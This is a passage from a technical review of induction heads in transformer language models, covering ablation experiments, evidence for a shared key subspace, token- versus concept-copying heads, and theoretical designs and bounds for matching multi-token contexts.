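#### What the low baselines limit

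Even the intact models rarely ranked B first in this test. An accuracy of 4.05% is 81 correct answers out of 2,000, and OLMo's 1.00% is 20. Guessing among the roughly 9,900 possible tokens would give about 0.01%, so the models were using the earlier pair to some extent.

In at least 95% of the texts, then, removing heads could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. When the model did answer correctly, B's logit may have been only slightly above the second-highest logit, so a small drop would have been enough to make the answer wrong. An accuracy of 0% therefore doesn't mean that the model had stopped raising B's logit altogether, and general damage to the model could look like a specific failure of induction. The change in B's logit would be more informative than accuracy.

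The 36% result in Pythia suggests that low accuracy isn't caused by a weak circuit. The edited model had fewer heads and no extra information, so the intact model must already have been able to find B in many texts where it predicted something else.

Xu tested the induction heads on ordinary text. At positions where the correct token had already appeared, removing the four induction heads in OLMoE reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. A similar test of the previous-token heads would strengthen the case for the second claim.

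#### Which heads could supply which?

OLMo's strongest previous-token head is in layer 11, but two induction heads in layers 2 and 4 account for nearly all of the model's accuracy on the test. A head can't read what a later layer writes, so the two induction heads would have to get their labels from weaker previous-token heads in layers 0 and 1.

The layer order also fits the two-head account in a smaller model with a different kind of attention. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 114-million-parameter model whose heads build their keys and values from a shared compressed vector, as DeepSeek's large models do. Its three strongest previous-token heads were in layers 2, 3 and 10, and all five induction heads were in layer 12. However, the induction scores were only 0.19 to 0.25, and the researchers didn't test whether the induction heads depended on the previous-token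 heads.

Xu's experiment makes it likely that induction in these models depends on previous-token heads, but it can't show which path their output takes, because removing an entire head changes the queries, keys and values of later heads, as well as the input to the MLPs.

### A shared subspace for the labels

Song and colleagues showed in the GPT-2 experiment described earlier that 50 directions in the residual stream were nearly enough for matching. They ran similar tests on nine other models, including Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

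They proposed that a model has one small subspace, which they call a bridge, where many previous-token heads write their labels and many induction heads look for them. In the ideal case,

$$\operatorname{span}\big(W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\big) = \operatorname{span}\big((W_{QK}^{\text{ind}})^{\top}\big)$$

where the span of a matrix is the set of directions its outputs can take. The left side contains the directions that a previous-token head writes to, and the right side contains the directions that an induction head's keys read from.

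To see whether trained heads come close to this, the researchers multiplied the two matrices for each pair of heads, $M = W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$, and calculated

$$z = \frac{\text{average diagonal entry of } M - \text{average of all entries}}{\text{standard deviation of all entries}}$$

A large $z$ means the pair tends to match a vector with itself, as induction requires. Pairs made from the ten strongest heads of each kind generally had much higher scores than random pairs.

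#### Swapping heads and restricting their keys

If the heads share a subspace, they should be partly interchangeable. Song and colleagues shuffled the QK circuits among the induction heads, so that each head computed its attention with another's weights. This only mildly reduced the probability of the correct token when the model continued a repeated random sequence. Replacing the induction heads' QK circuits with ones from randomly chosen other heads reduced it much more. The results were similar when they shuffled the OV circuits among the previous-token heads.

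Next, they estimated the bridge by combining the induction heads' QK circuits and taking the directions they read most strongly. They kept about 5% of the dimensions, which is 200 out of 4,096 in Llama 3 8B. If the columns of $V$ are these directions, the two edits were

$$W_{QK} \to W_{QK} V V^{\top} \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_{QK} \to W_{QK}\,(I - V V^{\top})$$

The first edit lets the keys use only the bridge, and the second lets them use everything else. The researchers applied each edit to a quarter of all heads. As in GPT-2, keeping only the bridge had little effect on accuracy, while removing it greatly reduced accuracy. Both edits let the queries use the whole residual stream, so the results are evidence that the matching information is in the keys.

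Removing the bridge gives weaker evidence about which component wrote to it. The bridge comes from the induction heads' weights, so removing it would disrupt those heads whichever component had written to it. The evidence for the connection to previous-token heads comes from the shuffling experiment and the match between the heads' weights.

The way heads were chosen for these interventions also favoured the two-head circuit. Song and colleagues kept only pairs with a $z$ of at least 2.3, which left an average of nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads per model, and only one previous-token head in Falcon 7B. This could have excluded high-scoring induction heads that work in some other way. Their weight comparison also treats the query and key as if they were at the same position, although rotary encoding changes the comparison with distance. They checked that this made little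 difference in their small trained model.

Path patching replaces a component's input along one chosen route, so it can test the keys more precisely. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses it to remove induction while a model copies a string. When the model has just repeated the token from position P, the method gives every head a replacement key at position P + 1 of the original string. For heads that copy backwards, it changes the values instead. This makes sense because such a head can find the earlier copy of the current token and copy its label, "preceded by A", which is V-composition.

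### What the keys contain in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most direct study of a commercial model's attention keys is Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally".

They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, that people can often interpret. Suppose feature $a$ has direction $u_a$ and strength $f_a(i)$ at position $i$. An attention score then splits into contributions from pairs of features:

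$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; u_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_b$$

The largest terms show which property of the current position matched which property of the earlier one. (The full version also has bias and error terms.)

The researchers found that, at the first "Sally", a small group of heads had turned an "Aunt" feature on the preceding token into a feature meaning "last token was Aunt", as the two-head account predicts. Later heads attended from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" partly because "Sally" carried a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle, and partly because they attended more to names in general.

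To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally" but left it in the values. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". The feature therefore had to be in the keys for induction to work on this text.

Another example comes closer to the original circuit. After "Aunt Mary Sue" has appeared, the model completes a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". A query feature for "Mary" matches a key feature for "token after Mary". A match between two aunt-or-uncle features also adds to the attention score.

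However, both stages were more selective than in the toy circuit. The heads that carried "Aunt" forward attended from first names to titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.", so they may not do the same for random tokens. The researchers also excluded the effect of position, which is central to an ordinary previous-token head. The intervention changed what the keys contained but did not remove the heads that had written that content.

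These examples support the third claim better than any survey of attention patterns, but they are a few prompts in a model from 2024.

### Following a small change through the layers

The two-head account leaves out MLPs, which the early models lacked. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, measured how much MLPs contribute to the induction signal in larger models.

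Luick gave each model 64 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. He shrank the input vector of one of the first 64 tokens, typically by 5%, and measured how much the residual stream changed at every later position.

Suppose the disturbed token is B, at position 10. B appears again at position 74, with A just before it at position 73. If the model predicts B at position 73 by induction, the disturbance should have a strong effect there, 63 positions after the disturbed token. An effect 64 positions later, at the second B, would show only that the model's computation there depends on the first B.

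In the early layers of Gemma-2-2B, the effect peaked at a distance of 64. The peak shifted to 63 mainly between about layers 15 and 20 of 26. In GPT-2 XL, it shifted smoothly between roughly layers 15 and 30 of 48. In Llama-3.2-3B, it moved back and forth several times in the early layers before settling at 63.

The early peak at 64 could come from same-token heads like those in Redwood Research's small model. In GPT-2 XL, which adds position embeddings to the residual stream, the peak could also come from the first step of pointer arithmetic. The method doesn't identify individual heads, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

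When the disturbance was below about 10%, doubling it roughly doubled the response and left the pattern across positions unchanged. The measurements therefore don't depend much on the exact size of the disturbance.

In Gemma, attention layers and MLPs contributed almost equally to the total signal at a distance of 63. An MLP works on one position at a time, so it can only process what attention has already brought there. Its contribution could come from amplifying the information about B, so the near-equal split doesn't mean that MLPs do half of the matching. Still, a complete account of induction in these models would have to include what the MLPs do with the heads' output, which the two-head circuit leaves out.

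### How one mechanism could copy, translate and sort

MLPs can also change what the heads match. Olsson and colleagues found three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that continued random sequences but did different things on other text:

| Head | Layer, out of 40 | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Category matching | 8 or 26 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

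On a repeated passage of *Harry Potter*, the literal copying head attended to the token that came next in the first copy. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, the translation head attended to the word in an earlier language that corresponded to the next word, so its attention jumped around when the word order differed.

The third head worked on lines such as "blue pear: 3" and "July bird: 0". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour, and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category, even if they shared no words with the current line.

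Olsson and colleagues list this third head in layer 8 in their table but in layer 26 in their text. The difference matters because the head can match categories only if earlier layers have already computed them, and a head in layer 26 has 18 more layers before it than a head in layer 8.

All three behaviours could come from the same operation. An induction head compares whatever information its queries and keys read from the residual stream. If they read token identities, the head continues exact repetitions. If they read meanings or categories written by earlier layers, the same comparison finds a translation or a line of the same type. Random tokens share no useful meaning, so the head can match them only by identity.

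For example, suppose a category-matching head adds 1.5 to its score when the first word's category matches and another 1.5 when the second word's does. If the text contains one earlier line of each of the four types, their scores are 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Softmax gives the correct line

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3} + 2e^{1.5} + 1} \approx 0.67$$

of the attention. Two moderate matches are therefore enough for a head to perform about as well as the one Olsson and colleagues observed, although this doesn't show that it uses these two features.

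Olsson and colleagues could only suggest this explanation, because they had no way to read the inputs of heads in models with MLPs. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found direct support for it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a head that copies literally, the main match was between "current token is X" in the query and "token after X" in the key. Another head, active on poetry, attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its query contained a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and its key contained one for a line break after an "ee" sound.

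This head then copied the line break as a literal induction head would, so only its QK circuit differed. The researchers found other heads that matched translations, opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and items at the same position in two lists.

Translation probably needs a different copying step as well. A head that copied the French word exactly would make the wrong token more likely when the model was writing German. This fits the translation head's low copying score.

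### What happens when the token-copying heads are gone?

If some heads copy exact tokens and others copy meanings, removing the token-copying heads should disrupt verbatim copying but leave the meaning intact. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) tested this in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Researchers chose heads by their effect on predictions rather than their attention patterns. They ran a model on a repeated sequence of random tokens, then on a version with a different first half, so that nothing repeated. They moved one head's output at a time from the first run into the second and measured how much the probability of the correct next token rose. They classified the heads with the largest effects as token-copying heads.

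To find heads that copy whole words, they placed a multi-token word or name in the text and measured each head's effect on its second token. "Waxwing", for instance, splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that raises the probability of "ax" before the model has produced "w" is probably copying the whole word. These concept-copying heads tended to attend to the end of the word, where models often store its meaning, while token-copying heads attended to the next token.

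The researchers then replaced the outputs of the strongest heads of each kind with their averages over ordinary text. Without its strongest token-copying heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Removing the strongest concept-copying heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy lists of English words after either removal, since either kind of head could copy them.

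With 32 token-copying heads removed, about 3% of the total, Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat. For example, it changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", and it moved or dropped other phrases. Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as more compact code that did the same thing.

Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results to Llama-2-7B on the word lists, but removing token-copying heads from Pythia-6.9B had less clear effects. So in at least three models, copying arbitrary tokens verbatim depends on a fairly small set of heads. The experiment doesn't show where those heads get their keys, because Feucht and colleagues didn't remove previous-token heads.

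It is unclear whether concept-copying or token-copying heads typically come first. Concept-copying heads were mostly in the early-middle layers of these models, and token-copying heads were more common in late layers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger and colleagues found literal copying mostly in early layers and looser matching in the middle layers. The two studies used different models and different methods. Feucht and colleagues looked for heads with a large effect on the output, whereas Luger and colleagues looked at attention.

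### When other heads compensate

Removing a head can make it look less important than it is, because other heads may take over. Several heads may already have been doing the same job, like the eight induction heads in Singh and colleagues' small model. Or, after the removal, another head may start attending to a token it would otherwise have ignored.

Kamath and colleagues suspected the second kind of compensation in the "Aunt Sally" example. To stop induction, they had to edit the keys of roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't editing, they needed fewer than half as many edits. The frozen heads could no longer shift their attention to "Sally", which suggests that they had done so in the first experiment. Kamath and colleagues left a fuller study for later work.

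Xu's results show that removing only a few heads can be misleading. In Pythia 410M, accuracy on the random-token test fell from 3.7% to 0.85% after Xu removed three heads, to 0.10% after eight, and to zero only after all eleven that met the cut-off for induction. Xu attributes this to induction being spread over more heads than in a smaller model, with each head less specialised. Some of the remaining heads could also have changed their attention after the first removals. Xu didn't freeze attention patterns, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

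The previous-token step also seems to be spread across several heads. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, removing any one of three induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points from a baseline of 16.1%, while removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered it by at most 1 point. Yet removing all the strong previous-token heads at once nearly eliminated correct answers in Xu's three larger models. If these models are similar, removing previous-token heads one at a time would probably not have revealed this dependence.

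Adding up the effects of single heads doesn't solve this problem. *Solution or Skeleton?* studied a different effect, in which a code model is more likely to write a finished function if the neighbouring one is finished. In two models, changing a group of heads together had 1.41 and 1.53 times the summed effect of changing each head separately, but in a third model the combined and summed effects were equal.

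A model may also be able to do a task without induction. Song and colleagues removed 50 induction heads from several large models and tested whether they could still supply the right one of two names. Accuracy barely changed with ordinary English names, but fell substantially when arbitrary symbols replaced them. Apparently, the models could use what they had learned about names and sentences to handle the ordinary names, but needed induction for the symbols.

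## How do induction heads match more than one preceding token?

An induction head that matches a single token can't distinguish between two earlier copies of it. In the text "x a p y a q x a", the last "a" has two earlier copies, one followed by "p" and one by "q", so the head gives "p" and "q" the same score. The last "a" comes after an "x", and so does the copy before "p", so a head that matched "x a" would predict "p".

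Common words make this a frequent problem in real text. By the end of a short story, "the" may have appeared hundreds of times, followed by many different words, while "opened the" may have appeared only once or twice.

*Transformers on Markov Data* defines an order-$k$ induction head as one whose attention from position $i$ is highest at exactly those positions $j$ where the $k$ tokens before $j$ are the same as the latest $k$ tokens:

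$$t_{j-r} = t_{i-r+1} \quad \text{for } r = 1, \dots, k$$

With $k = 1$, this is the ordinary induction head. If the scores are very large, the head divides its attention equally among the full matches, so each candidate token's share is the fraction of those matches that it followed. In an order-$k$ Markov chain, the next token depends only on the last $k$ tokens, so counting which tokens followed the full matches, with a little smoothing, gives the best possible prediction when nothing else is known about the chain.

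(Papers count differently. Some call a match on two tokens a 2-gram, and others call it a 3-gram because they include the predicted token. The numbers here always refer to the tokens matched.)

### One copying head for each distance

The most direct design has $k$ heads in the first layer, each copying the token at a different distance back, from 1 to $k$ positions. D'Angelo and colleagues specify all the weights for this design, and the earlier worked example was their case $k = 1$.

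For $k = 2$, each position holds three blocks after the first layer: the current token, the token one back and the token two back. A single second-layer head then uses the QK circuit

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \beta I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \beta I \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

where the rows are the blocks at the query position and the columns are the blocks at the key position. The first row compares the query's current token with the token one back from the key, as before. The second row compares the token one back from the query with the token two back from the key. Both comparisons are shifted by one position, so the best match is at the token that came after the earlier "x a".

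At the last "a", the query contains "a" and, one back, "x". With $\beta = 5$, the scores and attention weights are:

| Position | Current token | One back | Two back | Score, matching one token | Attention | Score, matching two tokens | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | – | – | 0 | 0.003 | 0 | < 0.001 |
| 2 | a | x | – | 0 | 0.003 | 0 | < 0.001 |
| 3 | p | a | x | β | 0.490 | 2β | 0.993 |
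| 4 | y | p | a | 0 | 0.003 | 0 | < 0.001 |
| 5 | a | y | p | 0 | 0.003 | 0 | < 0.001 |
| 6 | q | a | y | β | 0.490 | β | 0.007 |
| 7 | x | q | a | 0 | 0.003 | 0 | < 0.001 |
| 8 | a | x | q | 0 | 0.003 | 0 | < 0.001 |

(A dash marks a place before the start of the text, which matches nothing.)

In the one-token circuit, the query could come straight from the embedding of the current token. Here the query also needs information about the "x" before "a", which the embedding of "a" doesn't contain. Adding more tokens to the keys alone wouldn't help, since the head would have nothing to compare them with. The copying heads therefore have to supply the queries as well as the keys, so the circuit combines Q-composition with K-composition. The same previous-token head copies "a" to the position of "p" for use in the key, and "x" to the last position for use in the query.

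In the tensor notation from earlier, the matching rule now has two terms:

$$\mathrm{Id} \otimes A^{(1)} \otimes W_1 \;+\; A^{(1)} \otimes A^{(2)} \otimes W_2$$

where $A^{(r)}$ is the attention pattern of the head that looks $r$ positions back. Elhage and colleagues presented the one-token circuit as the minimal way to build an induction head, and they also gave a term for matching a second token.

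The direct design is simple, but it needs $k + 1$ heads, and the residual stream must store $k + 1$ tokens separately. With one-hot tokens and a vocabulary of size $S$, the version in *Transformers on Markov Data* has a width of $(k+2)S + k + 1$.

### Using more layers instead of more heads

A model can collect the same tokens with one head per layer if each head copies everything earlier heads have gathered. The first layer's head copies the previous token to each position, so each position holds two tokens. The second layer's head copies both tokens held two positions back, which makes four. The third layer's head copies all four tokens held four positions back, which makes eight. This is V-composition, and it resembles pointer doubling in k-hop induction.

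In the example, the first layer brings "a" to the position of "p" and "x" to the last position. The second layer brings "x" to the position of "p". A third layer can then compare the "x a" at the last position with the "x a" at the position of "p".

For a match on $k$ tokens, a position must hold $k + 1$ tokens, including its own. Collecting them takes $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ layers, and the matching head takes one more. A match on seven tokens would therefore take four heads in four layers, while the direct design would take eight heads in two layers.

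The theorem in *Transformers on Markov Data* gives only $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ layers in total, which seems to be a slip. For $k = 1$ it would allow a single layer to perform induction, and for $k = 6$ it would contradict a lower bound in the same paper.

Doubling reduces the number of heads needed but not the width. The residual stream still has to represent all the tokens distinctly, and the heads in later layers have to copy information about several tokens at once. Heads are narrow, so a trained model could probably copy only approximate information about four or eight tokens this way.

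### Packing the context into one vector

*Transformers on Markov Data* also shows that three layers with one head each are enough for any $k$. In this design, a head adds the tokens together instead of giving each its own block, and it weights them differently so that the sum still records their order.

Suppose a head attends to the last $k$ positions with weights in the ratio 1 : 3 : 9 and so on, from the newest token to the oldest. A positional score that rises by $\log 3$ with each step back and cuts off after $k$ steps produces these weights. For $k = 2$, the context "x a" becomes $a + 3x$ (leaving out a common factor), while "a x" becomes $x + 3a$. No two contexts of the same length give the same sum.

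The three layers work as follows:

1. The first head packs the last $k$ tokens, starting with the current one. This vector supplies the query.
2. The second head packs $k$ tokens in the same way but starts one position back. This vector supplies the key.
3. The third head compares the two. The query at the last "a" and the key at "p" both contain $a + 3x$, so they match.

The comparison works only if the model first rescales the packed vectors to the same length. Without rescaling, the query $a + 3x$ has a dot product of 10 with itself but 12 with $x + 3x = 4x$, the vector at a position after "x x", so the head would attend more strongly to the wrong position. After rescaling, the correct context scores 1 and "x x" scores 0.95. Standard transformers already include such a step, called layer normalisation.

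The width no longer grows with $k$, but the model needs much more precise numbers. If two contexts differ only in their most recent token, they differ only in the smallest term of the sum. For $k = 2$, such a mismatch scores 0.9. For $k = 8$ and a context of eight different tokens, it scores about 2 parts in 10 million below 1. To give the correct match a lead of 5, as in the worked example, the head would have to multiply its scores by about 27 million. The paper estimates that the number of bits needed per parameter grows in proportion to $\log T + k$, where $T$ is the length of the text.

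### Two layers with one head each

The second head in the three-layer design doesn't use the first head's output, so both heads can be in the same layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) uses this to build a two-layer model with two heads in the first layer and one in the second. It then removes one of the first-layer heads and uses the MLP between the layers to perform that head's function.

The remaining first-layer head packs the $k$ tokens before the current one into the key. To turn this key into the packed query, the MLP has to add the current token, which is still in the residual stream, and remove the oldest one.

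At the last "a" in the example, the two preceding tokens are "q" and "x", in that order, so the head writes $3x + 9q$ (again leaving out a common factor). The result must be $a + 3x$, so the MLP has to subtract $9q$ and add $a$.

The hard part is identifying the oldest token, "q", from the packed sum. That token always has more than two thirds of the total weight, because each power of 3 is more than twice the sum of all the smaller ones. The MLP can therefore have one unit for each token in the vocabulary, with a threshold of one half, so that only the oldest token's unit is active. It can then use that unit's output for the subtraction.

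This removes a layer without increasing the width, but the model still needs more precision as $k$ grows, and its MLP needs units for the whole vocabulary.

| Design | Layers | Heads per layer | MLP or rescaling needed? | Width with one-hot tokens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copying head per distance | 2 | $k$, then 1 | No | $(k+2)S + k + 1$ | Heads and width grow with $k$ |
| Doubling | $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil + 1$ | 1 | No | Up to $2k(S+1) + S$ | Depth and width grow with $k$ |
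| Packing in separate layers | 3 | 1 | Yes | $6S + 3$ | Precision grows with $k$ |
| Packing side by side | 2 | 2, then 1 | Yes | $6S + 3$ | Precision grows with $k$ |
| Packing, with the query rebuilt | 2 | 1 | Yes | $6S + 3$ | Precision grows with $k$, and the MLP does more |

### What smaller models can't do

Without MLPs and rescaling, the direct design is close to the best possible. *Transformers on Markov Data* proves this for attention-only models in which every layer before the last attends by position alone. If layer $\ell$ has $H_\ell$ heads, the last of $L$ layers can't contain an order-$k$ induction head when

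$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1} (H_\ell + 1) \le k - 2$$

Information can pass through a layer with $H_\ell$ heads by $H_\ell + 1$ routes, one through each head and one along the residual stream. The product of these counts over the layers before the induction head limits how many independent combinations of tokens a position can hold, and matching $k$ tokens requires nearly $k$ combinations. A two-layer model therefore needs at least $k - 2$ heads in its first layer, two fewer than the direct design uses. With one head per layer, two layers can't match four tokens and three layers can't match six.

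The assumption that early layers attend only by position is plausible for copying heads. In a small model the researchers trained on order-1 chains, the first-layer attention hardly changed between texts. But the proof rules out only exact order-$k$ heads, so an attention-only model could still predict well in some other way.

One layer is too few even with MLPs and rescaling. The same paper considers models that estimate how often each token followed a two-token match, to within $1/(3T)$, on every text of about $T$ tokens over three symbols. For one layer with $H$ heads, a residual stream of width $d$ and $p$ bits per number, it proves that

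$$(2H + d)\,p + 2 \;\ge\; \frac{T}{3}$$

In this proof, Alice and Bob again share a text. Each has a set of items, and they must find out whether the sets overlap, which takes at least one bit of communication per item. For each item, the text contains the symbol 2, then Alice's bit, then Bob's bit, where a bit is 1 if that person has the item. The text ends in "2 1", so the model must estimate how often "2 1" was followed by another 1, which is the fraction of Alice's items that Bob also has. If that fraction is above zero, the sets overlap.

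This bound depends on the sum of the number of heads and the width, whereas the bound in the one-token theorem of Sanford and colleagues depends on the product of the two. The difference arises because Alice can combine the outputs of all her heads into one vector before sending it. As before, the bound is weak for a particular small model. With 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit numbers, it applies only to texts longer than about 38,000 tokens.

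### Matching contexts that are only similar

All these designs look for identical tokens. *How Transformers Get Rich* defines a more general head that can also match similar contexts. If $X_i$ is the vector formed by joining the embeddings of the last $n - 1$ tokens up to position $i$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = X_i^{\top} W X_{j-1}$$

where $W$ can be any matrix. With the right $W$, the head can count some tokens as more important than others, or treat different tokens as alike. In a passage about the Dursley family, for instance, it could match "The D" to an earlier "Mr D" or "Mrs D" and predict the next piece of the name.

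The paper proves that, for any whole number $q$, two layers with $H$ heads each and no MLPs can approximate this head with an error of at most $(C/H)^q$, where $C$ grows in proportion to $nq^2$. The error arises because the paper uses a simple position encoding that lowers the attention score steadily with distance. The nearest token always scores highest, so no single head can attend mainly to the token two back.

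Several heads together can still copy that token. Suppose one head attends only to the previous token, and another gives it 99% of its attention, the token two back 0.99%, and so on. If the model subtracts 0.99 times the first head's output from the second's, the previous token cancels out. This leaves mostly the token two back, which the model can amplify about 100 times. This suggests that the search for heads that attend two positions back could miss some of the ways a model copies that token.

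An even more general version replaces the matrix with an arbitrary similarity function, such as one that matches words with opposite meanings. An attention score is always a dot product, so an MLP must turn the two contexts into vectors whose dot product approximates the function. The paper proves that an MLP can do this for well-behaved functions, with an error bound that grows as the text gets longer and shrinks as the MLP gets wider.

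### Small models trained on Markov chains

Researchers have used texts from randomly generated Markov chains to see which of these designs training produces. Each text has its own table of transition probabilities, so the model can't memorise the probabilities and has to estimate them from the text.

The models in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) were attention-only transformers with three heads in each layer, one more than the two copying heads the direct design needs to match two tokens. They learned to predict nearly as well as is possible from the last two tokens.

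It was less clear whether models with fewer heads could match more than one preceding token. According to *Transformers on Markov Data*, the earlier paper had reported that single-head models did no better than one-token matching. But in its own experiments, with long enough training, a two-layer transformer with one head per layer learned Markov chains of order 4, and a three-layer model learned chains of order 8, the highest tried. These standard transformers had MLPs and rescaling, which the earlier attention-only models lacked, so longer training may be only part of the explanation.

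Both results go beyond the limits for attention-only models, so if these transformers match the whole context, they must use their MLPs or rescaling. But low loss doesn't show how they do it.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* provides more direct evidence in its attention maps from a two-layer model with one head per layer, trained on order-3 chains. In the first layer, attention increased from the token one back to the token three back, then fell to zero for earlier tokens. A previous-token head would attend only to the token one back, and blurring recent tokens together wouldn't explain why the oldest of the three gets the most attention. Packing predicts this pattern, with weights of about 8%, 23% and 69% on the tokens one, two and three back. The second layer attended to the tokens after full matches. The maps can't show whether the MLP rebuilds the query as the proof describes.

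### Previous-token heads in series

A model trained on synthetic languages used multiple layers instead. For *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Wang and colleagues generated each language with a random automaton, a machine whose current state determines which symbols can come next. Each text contained several strings from one language, and the model had to predict their symbols.

In a model with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 both attended to the previous token. Layer 2 can label each position with the token before it, and layer 3 can then copy the previous token along with that token's label. Each position would then hold its two preceding tokens. The head in layer 5 attended to tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the text's last two tokens. For example, when the text ended in "nh", it attended to the tokens that had followed "nh"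 earlier.

This is similar to doubling, but layer 3 attends one position back instead of two, so each further layer would add only one token to the match. Both methods need two copying layers for a two-token match.

The attention maps are for a single example text, and the researchers didn't ablate the heads. But the models' predictions support the same account. Akyürek and colleagues measured the distance between pairs of predicted distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. The predictions of a 12-layer transformer were on average 0.21 from simple counts based on two-token matches, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. A two-layer transformer was closer to counts based on one-token matches (0.20) than on two-token matches (0.25).

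They also built induction heads with fixed attention into other models. Each of these heads attended equally to every position that followed a match of a given length, and only what it did with the tokens there was learned. The table shows how often the models' top prediction was a symbol that the language allowed:

| Fixed heads added | RetNet | GLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 52.6% |
| One-token matches | 81.4% | 81.9% |
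| One- and two-token matches | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| One-, two- and three-token matches | 94.0% | 94.6% |

RetNet and GLA are recurrent alternatives to the transformer. Both caught up with an ordinary transformer, which scored 92.6%, once they had heads for two-token matches.

Longer matches also helped on ordinary text. The researchers trained models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens and compared their perplexity, the exponential of the loss. In GLA, heads for one-token matches alone reduced perplexity by 0.7%, while heads for one, two and three tokens reduced it by 2.6%. The transformer improved most, by 6.7%, even though the new heads and their MLPs replaced layers with about the same number of parameters. Apparently a transformer of this size, trained on this much text, doesn't learn to match longer contexts as well as it could.

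### Long-prefix heads in language models

The two-layer language models from the earlier sections already matched longer contexts to some extent. In Redwood Research's early test, two-token matches contributed about 10% of the induction head's benefit.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that some first-layer heads in their model, one in particular, spread their attention over several recent tokens. These heads are a likely source of the information about extra tokens. The three-token window described earlier raised the share of the effect explained through queries and keys from 52.5% to 59.5%. A head that spreads its attention this way can record that "x" came shortly before "p", but not always exactly where.

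Induction heads in GPT-2 Small seem to have different roles. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) investigated why models have so many induction heads that appear to do the same thing. They trained sparse autoencoders to split each attention layer's output into features, then examined the ten features most closely tied to each of the two induction heads in layer 5. For head 1, these included features that were active only when at least two preceding tokens matched.

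They then tested both heads without the autoencoders, using random tokens. Head 1 gave less than 30% of its attention to the correct position when one token matched, and more than 70% when two or more matched. Head 5 gave about 70% with one matching token and only slightly more with longer matches.

The second test used passages from the training data of the form A B C … A B. The researchers replaced an A with a random token so that only B still matched. Head 1's attention to C fell from 55% to 5%, while head 5 still gave C 43% of its attention. Head 5 therefore responds to any earlier copy of the current token, while head 1 almost requires a longer match, so the two heads aren't redundant, at least in where they attend.

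The usual test for induction heads would not detect this difference, because at least two tokens match from the second token of the repeated copy onwards. Head 1 would score highly even though it rarely responds to a one-token match.

Kissane and colleagues studied the outputs of the heads but did not explain their QK circuits, so it is unknown whether head 1 gets its longer context from several copying heads, from previous-token heads in series, or in some other way.

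### A larger model

Heads in larger models also attend more strongly to tokens that follow longer matches, although the difference between heads looks less sharp. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels, comparing each head's attention to tokens that followed a match with its average attention at the same distance. Across all heads, attention was 1.7 times the average after a one-token match, 3.8 times after a two-token match and 4.6 times after a match of three or more tokens.

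Of the 107 heads that responded most strongly to one-token matches, 101 attended at least 1.5 times as much when the match was longer. For one head in layer 18, attention was 21, 176 and 147 times the average for successively longer matches. As in the masked diffusion models described earlier, most of the gain came from the second matching token.

These are measurements of attention on ordinary prose, without ablation. Long repeated phrases in novels are often names or set expressions, which might attract attention for other reasons. A test on random tokens, like the one for GPT-2 Small, would rule out that explanation.

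The weights partly show where the extra context comes from. Oskin examined 248 heads that read earlier text through their keys. For 167 of them, the earlier head with the strongest connection was in one of the first two layers. These earlier heads gave 49% of their attention to the previous token, compared with about 2% for heads in general. Each key also contained traces of several tokens. The token at the key's own position contributed most (with a norm of 4.9), and the four tokens before it contributed 2.6, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3. Packing with weights of 1, 3 and 9 would give the oldest token the largest share, so Mistral-7B doesn't seem to use that design.

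These heads also don't choose by match length alone. Oskin took the 16 heads that best predicted the next token by copying what had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A rule that always picked the occurrence with the longest match agreed with them only about half the time. In about 10% of cases, the heads were right and the rule was wrong, and in roughly four fifths of these, the token before the occurrence they chose differed from the token before the current one. After "said the", for example, they predicted "sergeant" by attending to an earlier "said my convict to the sergeant". There, "the" follows "to" instead of "said", but someone is speaking in both passages.

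## What does the circuit predict when several earlier passages match?

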